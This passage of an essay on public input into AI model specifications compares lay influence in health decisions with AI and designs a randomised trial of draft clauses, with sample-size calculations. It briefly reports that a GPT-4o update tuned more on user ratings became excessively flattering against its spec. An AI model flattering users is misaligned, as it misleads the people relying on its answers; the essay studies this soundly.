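Patients with one condition can form a charity, survey its members and send someone to a meeting, but a billion AI users can't easily organise like that. Frazier notes that Facebook once let its users vote on some policies, but the experiment failed because turnout was low. The clearest successes in AI involved narrower groups. Anthropic's added principle concerned disabled people, and the defenders of GPT-4o were attached to one product. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that organised groups have a better chance of changing decisions than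 users in general.

### No cost-effectiveness ratio

The cost-effectiveness ratio predicts most of NICE's decisions. AI developers have no equivalent, so values could matter more in their decisions. This is the best reason to expect lay people to have more influence in AI than in health.

However, outsiders can also use a ratio to hold the decider to its own standard. If patients convince a committee that a drug does more good than it had thought, the cost per QALY falls, and the committee has to deal with the new figure. No published figure changes when participants convince OpenAI that people want franker criticism of conspiracy theories, so the company can agree with them and still do nothing.

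AI companies do use numbers in training, and some of these come from the public. *SpecEval* recounts that in April 2025, an update that made more use of people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. Users had helped to change the model's behaviour without anyone asking them about the rule against flattery, which many of them might have supported.

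These differences have opposing effects, and nobody knows how large those effects are, so a rate from health, such as Brazil's 13%, can't be used as a forecast for AI. Lay people tend to have more influence when the decider has to give up little to agree with them. That pattern is more likely to carry over, because it has already appeared in both health and AI.

### A trial of draft clauses

To run the trial, a developer would publish the draft clauses of its next specification and randomly assign each to one of two groups. Staff would review the first group as usual. For the second, they would also get advice from a public panel.

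Judges would then compare the draft and final wording of each clause without knowing which clauses the panel had advised on. They would count a clause as changed only if it now called for different behaviour. Otherwise, staff could make the panel look influential by rewording a few sentences.

Random assignment would stop the panel from concentrating on the clauses most likely to change anyway.

Suppose staff change 13% of clauses without a panel and 25% with one. The number of clauses needed in each group is:

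n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.13)² = 7.84 × 0.3006 / 0.0144 ≈ 164

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the panel had no effect, the trial would wrongly find one about once in 20 times. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times in five.

The 13% is a placeholder taken from Brazil, where it already includes any influence the public had. A developer could get a better figure from its own past revisions.

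The trial would need 328 clauses in total. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, counted 225 "load-bearing" clauses in OpenAI's document. With 112 in each group, the trial's power would fall to about 64%. The current number of clauses may be lower, because the count predates the October 2026 reorganisation, which removed most of the detailed style guidance.

Detecting a smaller effect would take many more clauses. If the panel raised the rate from 13% to 19%, the trial would need about 580 clauses in each group, so researchers would have to combine clauses from several revisions or companies.

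### A better version of the trial

The panel could instead review every clause, and staff would see its advice on a random half of them. The Quebec trial did something similar with patients' votes. Judges could then check whether each final clause had moved towards what the panel wanted, including the clauses where staff never saw the advice.

This would also reduce the number of clauses needed, because fewer would move in the panel's direction by chance. If 5% moved that way without the advice and 17% with it, the formula gives 103 clauses in each group. The formula is less accurate when so few clauses change, and a more cautious version gives about 119, still close to the 112 that the Model Spec could supply. After the trial, staff could read the rest of the advice and revise the text again.

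Any extra reviewer might prompt some edits, so on the clauses where the staff don't see the panel's advice, they should see advice from someone else, such as outside experts. The trial would then test whether the public contributes something other reviewers don't.

The draw should also balance fixed rules and defaults between the groups, because OpenAI changes its fixed rules less readily.

### When clauses affect one another

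The calculation assumes that clauses are independent, but in a specification they often aren't. Suppose the panel persuades staff to let a model criticise politicians more bluntly. Staff may then revise the clause on religious leaders for consistency, even though that clause was in the group without panel advice. This spillover would make the panel look less influential than it was.

If spillover raised the rate of change in the group without advice from 13% to 17%, the gap between the groups would shrink from 12 percentage points to 8. The power of a trial with 164 clauses per group would then fall from 80% to about 43%, and getting back to 80% would take about 403 clauses per group. Spillover can also exaggerate the panel's influence if staff spend most of their time on its advice and neglect the other clauses.

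Assigning related clauses to the same group would reduce spillover, but the trial would need more clauses. With sets of five and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a set, it would need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many, or about 230 in each group. Claude's constitution is therefore a poor candidate for the trial, because its arguments are closely connected. The Model Spec is more suitable because it has more separate rules.

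Changing a clause doesn't guarantee that the model will behave differently either. Chan warns that developers might respond to public input by changing only the text. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts and found that compliance with the Model Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The developer could write similar prompts for each clause in the trial and test its models on them before and after the revision.

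### A log of every proposal

An easier measure is a public log that lists each proposal, whether the company adopted it, and why. Patient representatives have wanted something like this for years. Of the 24 accounts that Lopez Gousset and colleagues collected, nine included requests for more transparency about the process and five included requests for better feedback. One patient representative wanted evidence of influence beyond hearing that "it was really good that you were in the room".

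An ordinary log can't show what the company would have done anyway. Staff could partly solve this by recording their intended wording before they read the panel's advice. If they planned to keep a ban and then relaxed it as the panel suggested, the panel probably made a difference. Unlike the randomised trial, this method depends on staff recording their plans honestly.

Several people have proposed parts of such a log for AI. Chan suggests that developers document how public input shapes their specifications. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, wants Anthropic to consult the constitution's lead author and the latest Claude model about every change, and to say publicly if it overrules either. That would reveal disagreements with the lead author or the model, but not with the public. Outside AI, *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes a standard from IAP2, an association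 of participation practitioners, under which organisers promise to tell people how their input influenced the decision.

Beltoft and colleagues go furthest, proposing that the constitution itself record lasting disagreements, including the minority's preferred wording, who proposed it and why. To qualify, a disagreement would have to survive informed discussion, be shared by a group rather than held only by individuals, and concern values rather than facts. If the same group lost in version after version, outsiders could see the pattern and ask whether someone had captured the process.

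They tested their process only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. The process withstood attempts to insert harmful rules until more than 55% of the citizens were malicious. But the simulation assumed that every developer acted in good faith, so it can't show whether a company would ignore the public. The committee could also handle only 20 items a round, so even with no malicious citizens, an average of 465 were still waiting for review at the end.

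### Asking participants about the final text

The developer could also ask participants whether the final wording reflects their views. Tang and Green argue more generally in *6-Pack of Care* that the people an AI system affects should be able to check its results and whether its makers kept their promises. OpenAI did not ask participants about its final wording in 2025, although its account of what it had adopted, deferred and set aside seems to be the closest any developer has come to a log. No developer appears to have run the randomised trial.

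A simple yes-or-no question would invite polite answers, as NICE's forms probably did. A better check would be to show half the participants the old wording and the other half the new, without telling them which version they have, and ask how well it reflects their views. If 60% accepted the old wording and 70% the new, about 350 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have each run an exercise with about 1,000 people, so either company could run this check at its next revision. The check would show whether the new wording was closer to participants' views, but not whether their advice had caused the change.
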